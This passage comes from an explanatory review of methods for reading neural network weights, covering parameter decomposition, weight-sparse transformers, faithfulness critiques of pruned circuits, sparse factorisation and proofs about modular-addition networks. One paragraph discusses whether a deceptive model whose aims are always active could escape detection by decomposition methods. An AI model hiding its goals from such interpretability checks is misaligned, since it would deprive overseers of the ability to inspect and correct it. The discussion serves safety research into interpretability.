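Both graphs predict "her" more confidently than the full model does, because removing everything else also removes the parts of the model that favour different words. The six subcomponents can produce "her" but can't suppress those other parts. The larger graph is more robust, but its drop to 0.443 means that 150 subcomponents still don't account for everything.

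Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with "The prince lost his crown" and got a graph of 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also in the first graph at the same positions. Another small graph, of six subcomponents, was enough to predict "his". When they ran the princess prompt using only those six, the model again predicted "his". They take this as a sign that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something in the text indicates a female one.

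A second case study gives a reason to doubt that the small graphs are good explanations, and it doesn't rely only on an adversary, which could be too strict. After "< u , v", the full model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the second layer's attention output subcomponents at "v" from the full model lowers this to 0.015, so they clearly matter. But when Bushnaq and colleagues remove the same subcomponents from the graph and keep everything outside it switched off, the probability stays at about 1. With adversarial ablation, it falls to about 0.02, close to the result in the full model.

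They think many other methods for finding circuits have this problem, because those methods also test a circuit only by removing or replacing the rest of the network. The bracket example is good evidence that the problem can occur, but two short case studies in one model can't show how common it is.

Attribution graphs are also incomplete explanations because they don't contain enough information to calculate the model's output. Each line shows how strongly one node influences another on a single prompt, but not the function that connects them.

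### Editing emoticons

Understanding weights should make it possible to change them deliberately. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model predict "o" after the eyes of every emoticon, so that each became a surprised face. They couldn't simply make "o" more likely after every colon or other character used as eyes, because those characters have many other uses.

They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix that respond mainly to the first character of an emoticon. They edited one of them, keeping the direction it reads and replacing the direction it writes with a multiple of the vector that the model uses to predict "o". The edited model then predicted "o" after the eyes of emoticons.

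For comparison, they fine-tuned the same matrix with LoRA, which learns a small low-rank addition to the existing weights. Its training rewarded predicting "o" in the right places and penalised changes to the predictions for the 20 tokens on either side. They measured side effects as the KL divergence from the original model, both on these surrounding tokens and on other text:

- **LoRA with 10 training examples** had a better trade between predicting "o" and side effects than the manual edit on surrounding tokens, but not on other text.
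- **LoRA with 947 training examples** did better than the manual edit on both.

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the edit's side effects as "similarly low" to those of fine-tuning, while acknowledging a gap in performance. It also presents the edit as evidence that VPD finds real mechanisms in the model. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the edit replaced whatever the subcomponent originally wrote. The edit's success shows that the direction the subcomponent reads detects emoticons well, but such a direction could have supported the same kind of edit if another method had found it.

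Bushnaq and colleagues are more cautious, and admit that they chose an easy case, in which a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons. They note that the layer after the edit may respond to the new output in unwanted ways, and that a better choice of direction might avoid this. They see manual edits as most useful when examples for fine-tuning are hard to find. The edit needed no training, although finding the subcomponent required decomposing the model.

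### More complex computations and larger models

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns how subcomponents interact at the nonlinearities inside MLP layers. Bushnaq and colleagues mostly summarise these interactions with gradients, which are accurate only near the prompt where they were measured. The graphs can therefore show that information about "princess" reaches the output without explaining how the neurons along the path transform it. An explanation that could replace the model's calculation would have to include that transformation.

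A reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether the method depends on each component mattering at only a few tokens. The reader worried that the circuits most worth finding, such as those behind deliberate deception, might be active much of the time in a model where they were dangerous. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that VPD can find parts in constant use, like the pair that attends to recent tokens. But if a layer had many circuits all active at every token, the method would have trouble separating them. This becomes more manageable if some of the circuits are inactive on some inputs, unless they always switch on and off together.

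This limits how useful the method could be for safety. VPD might still separate out a behaviour that is common but sometimes absent. But if a model's aims affected everything it did, there would be no inputs where they were inactive to compare against, and VPD might merge them with other mechanisms that are always active.

Nobody knows how well the results would hold in the much larger models that people use. Bushnaq and colleagues mention earlier work that applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 small, but that work didn't test the decomposition against an adversary. They also decomposed a two-layer model trained on simple stories and found its components and graphs cleaner than those of the main model. The difference may come partly from the stories being much less varied than the main model's text, but it could also mean that explanations become messier as models learn more.

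Another obstacle is the computation and tuning that decomposition requires. The decomposition used about a quarter as many texts as the model's original training, and each step also trained the large network that predicts importance. Several settings usually need adjusting for each new model, and three of them need extensive tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model only on the kind of text one wants to study, which might take much less computation but wouldn't reveal all of the model's parts.

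When they announced the paper, the researchers called the approach more or less ready to apply at scale to models people care about, though Goodfire expects that it will probably need further changes first. *SVD and VPD* (bigsnarfdude, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, reports applying VPD to a model with 13 billion parameters, almost 200 times as many as in the original study, to find out which stage of training had produced a behaviour. The post appeared one day after Goodfire published the paper. Because the small model needed so much tuning and checking, that timing alone is a reason to wait for independent confirmation.

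## Networks trained so that single weights can be read

Parameter decomposition looks for readable parts in a network that wasn't trained to have them. Researchers can also train a network so that its raw weights are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training transformers with most of their weights at exactly zero. In an ordinary transformer, which they call dense, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to every dimension of the residual stream. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

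### The training step

Each training step begins with an update from AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser. Gao and colleagues then keep the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix has four weights, of which only two can be nonzero. Before a step they are 0.8, −0.5, 0 and 0, and the update changes them to 0.7, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Keeping the two largest leaves 0.7, 0, 0.3 and 0, so the third weight has replaced the second. (Real updates are much smaller.) Because the optimiser also updates weights that are zero, connections can appear and disappear throughout training.

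The model starts out dense, and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training. Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, which makes it less likely to stop responding. Gao and colleagues also allow only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero at various points inside each layer.

Sparse training favours particular axes, so a single dimension of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call a channel, can have its own meaning. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about the method, presents weight sparsity as a straightforward way to be sure that units interact sparsely and without interference weights.

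The models learn to predict Python code from a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. A separate dense table adds a score for each pair of adjacent tokens, so the sparse weights don't have to store which token usually follows which. The table has about 4.2 million entries, but each one has an obvious meaning.

### Isolating a circuit

Even a sparse model has too many connections to read all at once, so Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks and looked for the part of the model that performs each one. In each task, the model chooses between two completions, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string.

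They describe the model as a graph. A node is a neuron, one dimension of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To prune the graph for a task, they give every node a learned number and keep the node only if its number is positive. They fix each deleted node at its average activation over the training text. The numbers are trained to minimise

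task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. A switch between keeping and deleting has no useful gradient, so they substitute the gradient of a smooth curve. They usually look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right completion a probability of about 86%.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicts code about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had on average about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. When they deleted only a task's circuit, performance on that task became much worse.

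### Closing a quotation mark

The simplest circuit they describe, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In this task the opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token, and the model has to store which of the two possible tokens appeared.

Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening token. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. With simplified values, they work like this:

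| Token | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | 1 | 1 |
| Opening single quote | 1 | −1 |
| Any other token | 0 | 0 |

A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query is nearly constant. If the query is 10, the opening quote gets a score of 10 and every other token gets 0, so in a text of 20 tokens the opening quote receives over 99.9% of the attention. The head therefore copies 1 or −1 to the end of the string, where a positive value favours a closing double quote and a negative value favours a closing single quote.

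This explanation covers every step and every weight involved, and it applies to any string in the task. It describes the units themselves less completely. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges of the two neurons and the head's key and value channels. Some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others also respond to something else.

Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the query is constant by replacing it with a fixed value on all the training text. The loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. Treating the query as constant therefore loses about a sixth of the head's contribution across all text, although it may lose much less on this task.

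### Predicting a model's mistakes

A circuit for closing lists gives stronger evidence, because it predicts mistakes that the full model makes. The model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One channel detects opening brackets. An attention head averages this signal over all tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list.

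Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. But the average also depends on length. If the nested list runs to 20 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.1 and the model should mistake it for a flat list. A stray opening bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake.

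Gao and colleagues found both mistakes. They confirmed the effect of length in the intact model, and dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Someone who knew only that the model closes short lists correctly would have had no reason to expect it to fail on long ones.

The researchers chose to study this circuit and two others by hand because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of work. For the bracket circuit, they also removed some redundant parts and rescaled two nodes to compensate. The parts they describe, together with some they left out, have about 1,500 edges to the rest of the model. They think it would be hard to trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

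The circuits for more complex tasks were less tidy, with several nodes sharing a concept and also serving other functions. Weight sparsity therefore reduces superposition but does not eliminate it.

### The cost of sparsity

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On the H100, a common processor for AI, the circuits for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

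Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it, so they don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. When the total number of weights in a sparse model stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both the circuits and the predictions, because more connections are possible during training. But it is still difficult to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

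One proposal for existing models is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" between them. A bridge before each attention and MLP layer translates activations between the two models in both directions. The training loss penalises translation errors. It also penalises the KL divergence between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that begin in one model and switch to the other partway through.

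To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that opened with a double quote. They changed the sparse model's channel for quote type to the value it would have after a single quote, translated the change through a bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

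These tests show that a meaningful channel in the sparse model corresponds to a usable direction in the dense one, but not that the dense model computes or uses that direction through the same steps. An explanation of the dense model's weights would have to show that too. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important kinds of text, such as examples of deception, where the computation required might be acceptable.

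### Circuits that are not in the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with small models trained on simple stories. He used three tasks:

- **Pronouns:** choosing "he" or "she" after a prompt such as "when leo ran to the beach".
- **Two names:** choosing "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people.
- **Questions:** choosing a question mark or a full stop.

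The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on the tasks with names. On the tasks with questions, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, as Gao and colleagues had found.

But Drori suspected that the pruning could find circuits the model doesn't use, because earlier researchers had made networks with random weights perform well on image tasks by masking parts of them. Even 1,000 nodes have about 10³⁰¹ possible subsets, and some of them may give the right answers by accident.

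He tested this with a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size is somewhat informative. Still, someone who saw only the 30-node circuit could have mistaken it for a mechanism the model had learned.

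Circuits for the real tasks also behaved differently from the original model. In one pronoun circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the prompt, while the same head in the original model attended strongly to the name. The circuit still worked because it kept only value channels that are close to zero on everything except names. Pruning also changed what other nodes responded to. One node was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original model, and another detected questions only after pruning.

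The clearest failure came on prompts unlike the ones used for pruning. In the task with two names, Drori pruned the model on prompts where one person was male and the other female, such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". A model can get the pronoun right on these prompts either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules disagree when both people have the same gender. The intact model was right on 89% of the mixed-gender prompts and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it must have been using something like the first rule.

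Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting values, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer on same-gender prompts, because they implemented the second rule. An explanation based on one of these circuits would have been simple and accurate on the task, but it would have described the model incorrectly.

Normalisation makes such shortcuts easier. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.1 to the direction that favours the right answer, and the residual stream has a length of 10. Dividing by the length leaves a signal of 0.1. If pruning keeps only one of these nodes but also shrinks the stream to a length of 0.5, the signal after normalisation is 0.2. The right answer becomes more likely even though pruning removed nine of the ten nodes. Drori prevented this by making the pruned model use the original model's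 scaling, and the circuits became much larger. They generalised better to same-gender prompts in one model but worse in another.

Drori attributes the failures to the pruning, not to sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues set deleted nodes to their average values, but Drori set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, he thinks averages might have been more faithful, though they would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name. One commenter on his post was surprised, having generally found that averages gave smaller circuits.

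Another commenter had seen the same problem when pruning graphs made by parameter decomposition. If you can delete any combination of nodes, you can choose deletions whose effects cancel out. The commenter recommended letting an adversary choose which unneeded nodes to restore, as VPD does.

Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits don't meet the strictest standard, under which one can replace any irrelevant node's activation with a value it takes on other text. Drori's results most weaken their comparison of circuit sizes, because that comparison depends on automatic pruning. The results weaken the evidence for the bracket circuit less, because predictions based on that circuit held in the intact model. Drori suggests repeating the size comparison with a pruning method that passes a faithfulness test.

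### Testing one weight at a time

Drori's problem arises when a search deletes thousands of nodes to fit one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid it by removing a single weight from an otherwise intact model, without choosing a task. They call a weight interpretable if a short description can identify where in ordinary text the weight matters.

They use ablation to find the positions that account for the top 90% of the total KL divergence, then give a language model up to eight tokens of text on either side of each position. The language model writes 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that returns true or false at every position. For example, one function returns true when the current token is "import" or "from".

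To score a description, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measure four losses. L₀ is the loss of the intact model and L₁ is the loss without the weight. L_in is the loss when the weight operates only where the description is true, and L_out is the loss when it operates only where the description is false. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_in − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_out − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

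Recovery is the share of the weight's effect that comes back when the weight operates only at the described positions, and inverse is the share that comes back when it operates everywhere else. A weight passes if its best description scores at least 0.75.

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.3400, removing a weight raises it to 2.3410, and the proposed description of the weight is "the current token is a number". If the weight operates only on numbers, the loss is 2.3401, so recovery is 0.9. If it operates everywhere except on numbers, the loss is 2.3408, so inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of recovery (0.9) and one minus inverse (0.8), and the weight passes. Recovery and inverse don't have to add up to 1, because attention lets a change at one position affect predictions at later ones. If the description were "the current token is a two-digit number" and the loss with the weight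 operating only there were 2.3404, recovery would be 0.6 and the description would fail.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject any description that is true at more than half of all positions, because a description that is true everywhere would be uninformative but still get a perfect score, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. This coverage cap also protects against lucky guesses, since a description that is true at a random half of the positions recovers about half of the effect and so scores about 0.5.

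### How many weights pass

Choosing the best of 100 descriptions could still reward one that happens to fit a particular sample of text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested each winning description on new text. For their strictest measure, the robust rate, they used ten further samples and required the average score to be at least 0.75 and clearly distinguishable from that of an uninterpretable weight. They applied the test to the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and a small dense model from the Pythia family:

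| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on one new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are percentages of a sample of nonzero weights in MLP layers. The abstract gives 12 to 31% as the share of weights that have a description, but that range matches no column of the table, and the paper doesn't explain what the range measures. The abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. These conference figures are the rates on one new sample, and the robust rates are much lower.

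The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and were trained on the same stories. The sparse model's robust rate is about six times the dense model's. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but not the order of the four models.

Part of the gap may come from how easy the weights are to measure. In a dense model, more weights contribute to each computation, so removing one usually has a tiny effect. When the effect is below about one millionth of a unit of loss, numerical noise dominates the score. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found most of the robustly interpretable weights among those with larger effects. In the sparse models, about a quarter of these larger-effect weights passed, but the dense models had hardly any such weights. The test can't distinguish a weight with no clear use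 from one whose effect is too small to measure.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also argue that one can explain the great majority of a sparse model's parameters, because zero weights are trivially interpretable. This is true, but almost all of the explained parameters are zeros. If 99% of the weights are zero and 15% of the others pass, the nonzero weights that pass make up only 0.15% of the total.

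### Nine weights into one neuron

The method can reveal distinctions that a neuron's activations don't show. One neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues responds mostly to numbers, so a researcher looking at activations would label it "detects digits". It has nine nonzero input weights, and the pipeline gave each one its own description. Different weights matter on single digits, two-digit numbers, three-digit numbers, numbers in general, or other tokens.

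A simplified version shows how these fit together. Suppose three channels are each 1 on numbers of one length and 0 everywhere else:

neuron input = w₁ · (one digit) + w₂ · (two digits) + w₃ · (three digits)

On "42", only the middle channel is active, so the neuron's input is w₂, and removing w₁ or w₃ would change nothing. The neuron responds to all three kinds of number because it adds the channels together, and its activation alone doesn't show which weight was responsible.

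The example also suggests why input weights in a sparse model can have clear descriptions. A weight has no effect when the channel it reads from is zero, so its description can only cover places where that channel is active. Part of what the method finds may therefore be the channel's meaning. The weight's description can still be narrower than the channel's, because the weight matters only where the neuron's response also affects the prediction.

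Another weight, in the circuit for closing quotation marks, stops the model from predicting a closing mark too early. When descriptions could refer only to the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because the same mark can open one string and close another. Allowing descriptions to refer to the previous eight tokens raised the best score to 0.83. Whether a weight counts as interpretable therefore depends on the language available for describing it. Python functions of this kind can't easily express that a phrase refers to a person, for instance, so the method will miss weights whose uses require such descriptions.

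A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero input weights, but only the strongest 20 had measurable effects. Six of these raise the neuron's activation on verbs of speech. Three lower it on words such as "thought" and "believed", which separates speaking from thinking. Several others affect it on commas and full stops. Not all 20 weights' descriptions passed the test. The description of one weight as mattering for "would" and "could" had a recovery of only 0.27.

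### When a weight matters and what it does

Knowing when a weight matters doesn't tell us what it computes. In the XOR network, the weight of −2 from h₂ to the output matters when both inputs are 1. That description would stay the same if the weight were changed to −1 or 5, even though the network's answer would then be wrong. It omits that the weight cancels the 2 coming from h₁.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge this limit. The sign of a weight helps a little. In the neuron for verbs of speech, for example, it separates the weights that raise the activation from those that lower it. A full explanation would also need to cover how the neuron combines its inputs and how later layers use the result. Removing weights one at a time can also miss two weights that do the same job, as Arora and colleagues pointed out for virtual weights.

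### Sparse factors for existing models

All of these results depend on having a sparse model, and the models people use are dense. Learned components, as in VPD, are one way to find units in a dense model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead replace a dense matrix with the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

A new set of units lies between A and B. Each unit reads from the inputs that have nonzero weights in its column of A and writes to the outputs that have nonzero weights in its row of B. The unit for "a word has just ended", described earlier, had this form.

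Each unit is a rank-one piece of the matrix, like a VPD subcomponent, but Yan and colleagues look for pieces with few connections, and any number of them may be active at once. VPD instead looks for pieces that the model needs on few inputs, and each piece can connect to every dimension.

They choose A and B to minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of real activations h, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. Finding the best solution is impractical, so they use a method from model compression that improves A while holding B fixed, then B while holding A fixed, and repeats. Using real activations means that errors in directions the model rarely uses cost little. Without any data, one can make AB as close as possible to W itself. When the factors had a quarter as many nonzero entries as W, this version had a relative error of 0.366 in the weights, compared with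 0.415 for the version fitted to activations. But the fitted version did less damage to the model's predictions.

Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix at a time in GPT-2 small and several Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They ranked the units by estimated effect on a task, kept the highest-ranked ones and fixed the rest at their averages. Their circuits used fewer connections than circuits built from transcoders or a modified version of VPD for the same task performance. Fitting the factors took less than 1% of the data the other methods needed to reach the same accuracy.

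Counting connections favours a method designed to have few of them, but control experiments suggest that the sparsity does help. Yan and colleagues factored the same GPT-2 matrix exactly, once by singular value decomposition and once using random directions, and both versions needed more connections than the sparse factors. A small edit using one unit from the sparse factors also raised the logit of "down" relative to "left" by 0.216 after "The opposite of up is", which multiplies the odds by about 1.24. The edit had very little effect on seven unrelated prompts.

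These factors are still much denser than the networks that Gao and colleagues trained. An MLP output matrix in GPT-2 small has about 2.4 million weights. In one analysis, Yan and colleagues used 9,208 units for the model's 12 MLP output matrices, or about 767 for each. If the factors had half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, each unit would have about 1,500 connections. The whole circuit for closing quotation marks in Gao and colleagues' work has 9 edges. Half of each unit also depends on arbitrary axes, because the unit reads from neurons but writes to the residual stream, whose dimensions are arbitrary.

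Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small at once. Small errors accumulated across the layers, and the loss was 3.90. They then trained the nonzero values further without adding connections, which lowered the loss to 3.44. A model trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but it needed 2.9 billion tokens of text. The factored model needed about 21 million, not counting the text that GPT-2 had already learned from. After the extra training, the factors describe a revised model, whose computations may differ from those of the original.

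Some units are easier to label than others. In a circuit for comparing numbers, Yan and colleagues looked at six of the highest-ranked units. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two seemed to concern syntax and names. They also found widespread interactions, through the nonlinearity, between units that feed the same MLP layer, and they warn against assuming that each unit works independently or has only one meaning.

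## Deriving behaviour from the weights without running the network

Most of the methods so far run the network on sample inputs, either to find its parts or to check what they do. A stricter standard for understanding a network's weights is being able to work out what the network will do from the weights alone. This is possible for the XOR network, whose output depends only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂. When s is at most 1, h₂ is 0 and y = s. When s is above 1, y = s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s. From these formulas, a reader can tell without running the network that y never exceeds 1 for any inputs between 0 and 1.

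### How nonlinearities get in the way

The proof needs two cases because h₂ can be on or off. Within each case the network is a weighted sum, but the input determines which weights the sum includes. Every further ReLU neuron can double the number of cases, so a layer of 50 neurons could have about 10¹⁵, and the MLP layers of language models have thousands of neurons. Many language models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The slope of a GELU neuron changes gradually with its input, so the effect of its weights does too, and the inputs don't divide into separate cases.

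*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) counts the numbers needed for a full description. Without nonlinearities, k matrices of size m × m reduce to one matrix of m² numbers, but with a ReLU between them, the description needs all km². *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) notes that researchers have usually treated MLP layers as irreducible for this reason. Even VPD's attribution graphs only approximate the computation inside MLP layers.

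### Modular addition

An early success came from a network small enough to work through completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

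They concluded that it turns addition into rotation. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), a point on a circle. The attention and MLP layers combine the points for a and b:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights then give each possible answer c the score

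cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which is highest when c is the right answer. One frequency would leave very little margin. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 and 112/113 of a turn is almost a full circle. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they all count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores only 1.40.

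Nanda and colleagues read the first and last steps of the network's computation from its weights. For the first step, they applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the embedding. Each dimension of the embedding holds one number for each of the 113 tokens, and only six frequencies were large across these lists. The network used five of them later. The size of each frequency doesn't depend on the arbitrary axes of the residual stream. For the last step, they multiplied the MLP layer's output matrix by the unembedding to get a table of weights from each neuron to each answer. Ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced this table with an error below 0.55% of its size.

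The middle step came from running the network on every pair of inputs and measuring the neurons' activations along the ten directions that the output weights read. The predicted sines and cosines of w(a + b) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing, while removing everything else halved the original loss.

These results strongly support the account of the MLP layer's inputs and outputs. They don't explain how ReLU neurons, which can't multiply, produce products of sines and cosines. Nanda and colleagues found that quadratic formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency closely matched the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons, but those formulas weren't derived from the weights.

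### What the MLP layer computes

Yip and colleagues worked out the missing step in a related network, which adds modulo 59 and always splits its attention equally between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues had found that such networks use a method they named the "pizza" algorithm, rather than the "clock" algorithm that Nanda's network uses. The network averages the two numbers' points on the circle. The average lies halfway between them, at the angle w(a + b)/2, so the MLP layer has to double this angle.

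Each neuron has a phase φ, its own starting angle on the circle. Leaving out a factor that is the same for all neurons of one frequency, the neuron's activation is max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)), and its output weight to answer c is cos(wc + 2φ). Yip and colleagues found this doubling of the phase in the trained weights. The phases are spread around the circle, so adding up the neurons' contributions is like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles, one for each neuron. The exact area is

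∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running once around the circle. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. With only 12 neurons, spaced 30 degrees apart, the rectangles for a = b = c = 0 add up to 0.72, compared with an exact area of 0.67.

This formula holds for every a, b and c, so it replaces a list of all the cases. It also makes it possible to guarantee a maximum error, because the curve's slope is never steeper than 2 and the gaps between the neurons' phases therefore limit how wrong the rectangles can be. Yip and colleagues calculated this limit from the weights, without trying any inputs. It was a relative error of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues attribute the difference to not knowing how to account for errors that cancel, such as when the rectangles are too crowded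 in one place and too sparse in the next.

Their analysis also corrected the pizza account. When a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average is near the centre, so the pizza account predicts scores close to zero. The network's real scores don't drop this way, and the clock formula explained 98% of their variation, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. Most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice the main one, which contributes most to the right answer where the main one fails. Earlier researchers had missed this even though the network was one of the best understood in the field.

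Similar explanations may apply to other networks. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports that first-layer neurons in several architectures trained on this task closely follow a wave in a plus a wave in b. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network whose weights are exact waves with random phases adds correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. Trained networks have finite width and imperfect waves, so a result about one still needs an error bound like the one Yip and colleagues calculated.

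### Layers without a separate nonlinearity

Finding that integral took a good deal of ingenuity, and most MLP layers probably have no such formula. The alternative is to build networks whose layers are easier to analyse. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied bilinear layers, which Lee Sharkey had proposed for this purpose in 2023. A bilinear layer calculates two weighted sums for each hidden unit and multiplies them:

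g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If w and v are the rows of W and V that belong to unit a, then

gₐ = (w·x)(v·x) = Σ wᵢ vⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs. The products wᵢvⱼ form a matrix that gives the effect of each pair of inputs on the unit. Stacking the matrices for all the units gives a three-dimensional array, or third-order tensor, which describes the layer completely. The same formula applies to every input, so there are no cases to separate.

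Take a layer with two inputs and two units:

W = [[1, 0], [1, −1]]

V = [[0, 1], [1, −1]]

The units compute g₁ = x₁x₂ and g₂ = (x₁ − x₂)². If the inputs are 0 or 1, g₁ is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and g₂ is XOR, which needed two ReLU units. The matrix for g₁ is [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. Since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are equal, we can split the weight equally between them and write the symmetric matrix [[0, ½], [½, 0]] instead.

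Every symmetric matrix has eigenvectors at right angles to one another, each with an eigenvalue λ. If the eigenvectors have length 1, the output is the sum of λ(v·x)² over all of them, where v is now an eigenvector. For g₁ this gives

x₁x₂ = ½ · ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½ · ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

On the input (1, 0), the two terms are ¼ and −¼, which cancel. On (1, 1), they are 1 and 0. A later layer may use a weighted sum of units, whose matrix is the same weighted sum of the units' matrices. The sum g₁ + g₂, which is 1 when at least one input is 1, has the matrix [[1, −½], [−½, 1]], with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5.

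Dropping eigenvectors with small eigenvalues simplifies the layer, and we can calculate from the weights a limit on how much this changes the output. If every dropped eigenvalue has an absolute value of at most 0.01, the output changes by at most 0.01 times the squared length of x, whatever x is. Pearce and colleagues suggest that such guarantees might eventually be useful for safety.

### Digits and stories

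Pearce and colleagues calculated the eigenvectors for each digit's output in networks trained on images of handwritten digits, and displayed them as pictures. Only a few of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two most important eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Networks trained separately had very similar top eigenvectors.

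The pictures also showed that a network trained without added noise relied on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues used this to design patterns from the weights, without running the network, and then tested them and found that they caused misclassification. Predicting a failure is better evidence of understanding than finding that the eigenvectors look like parts of digits.

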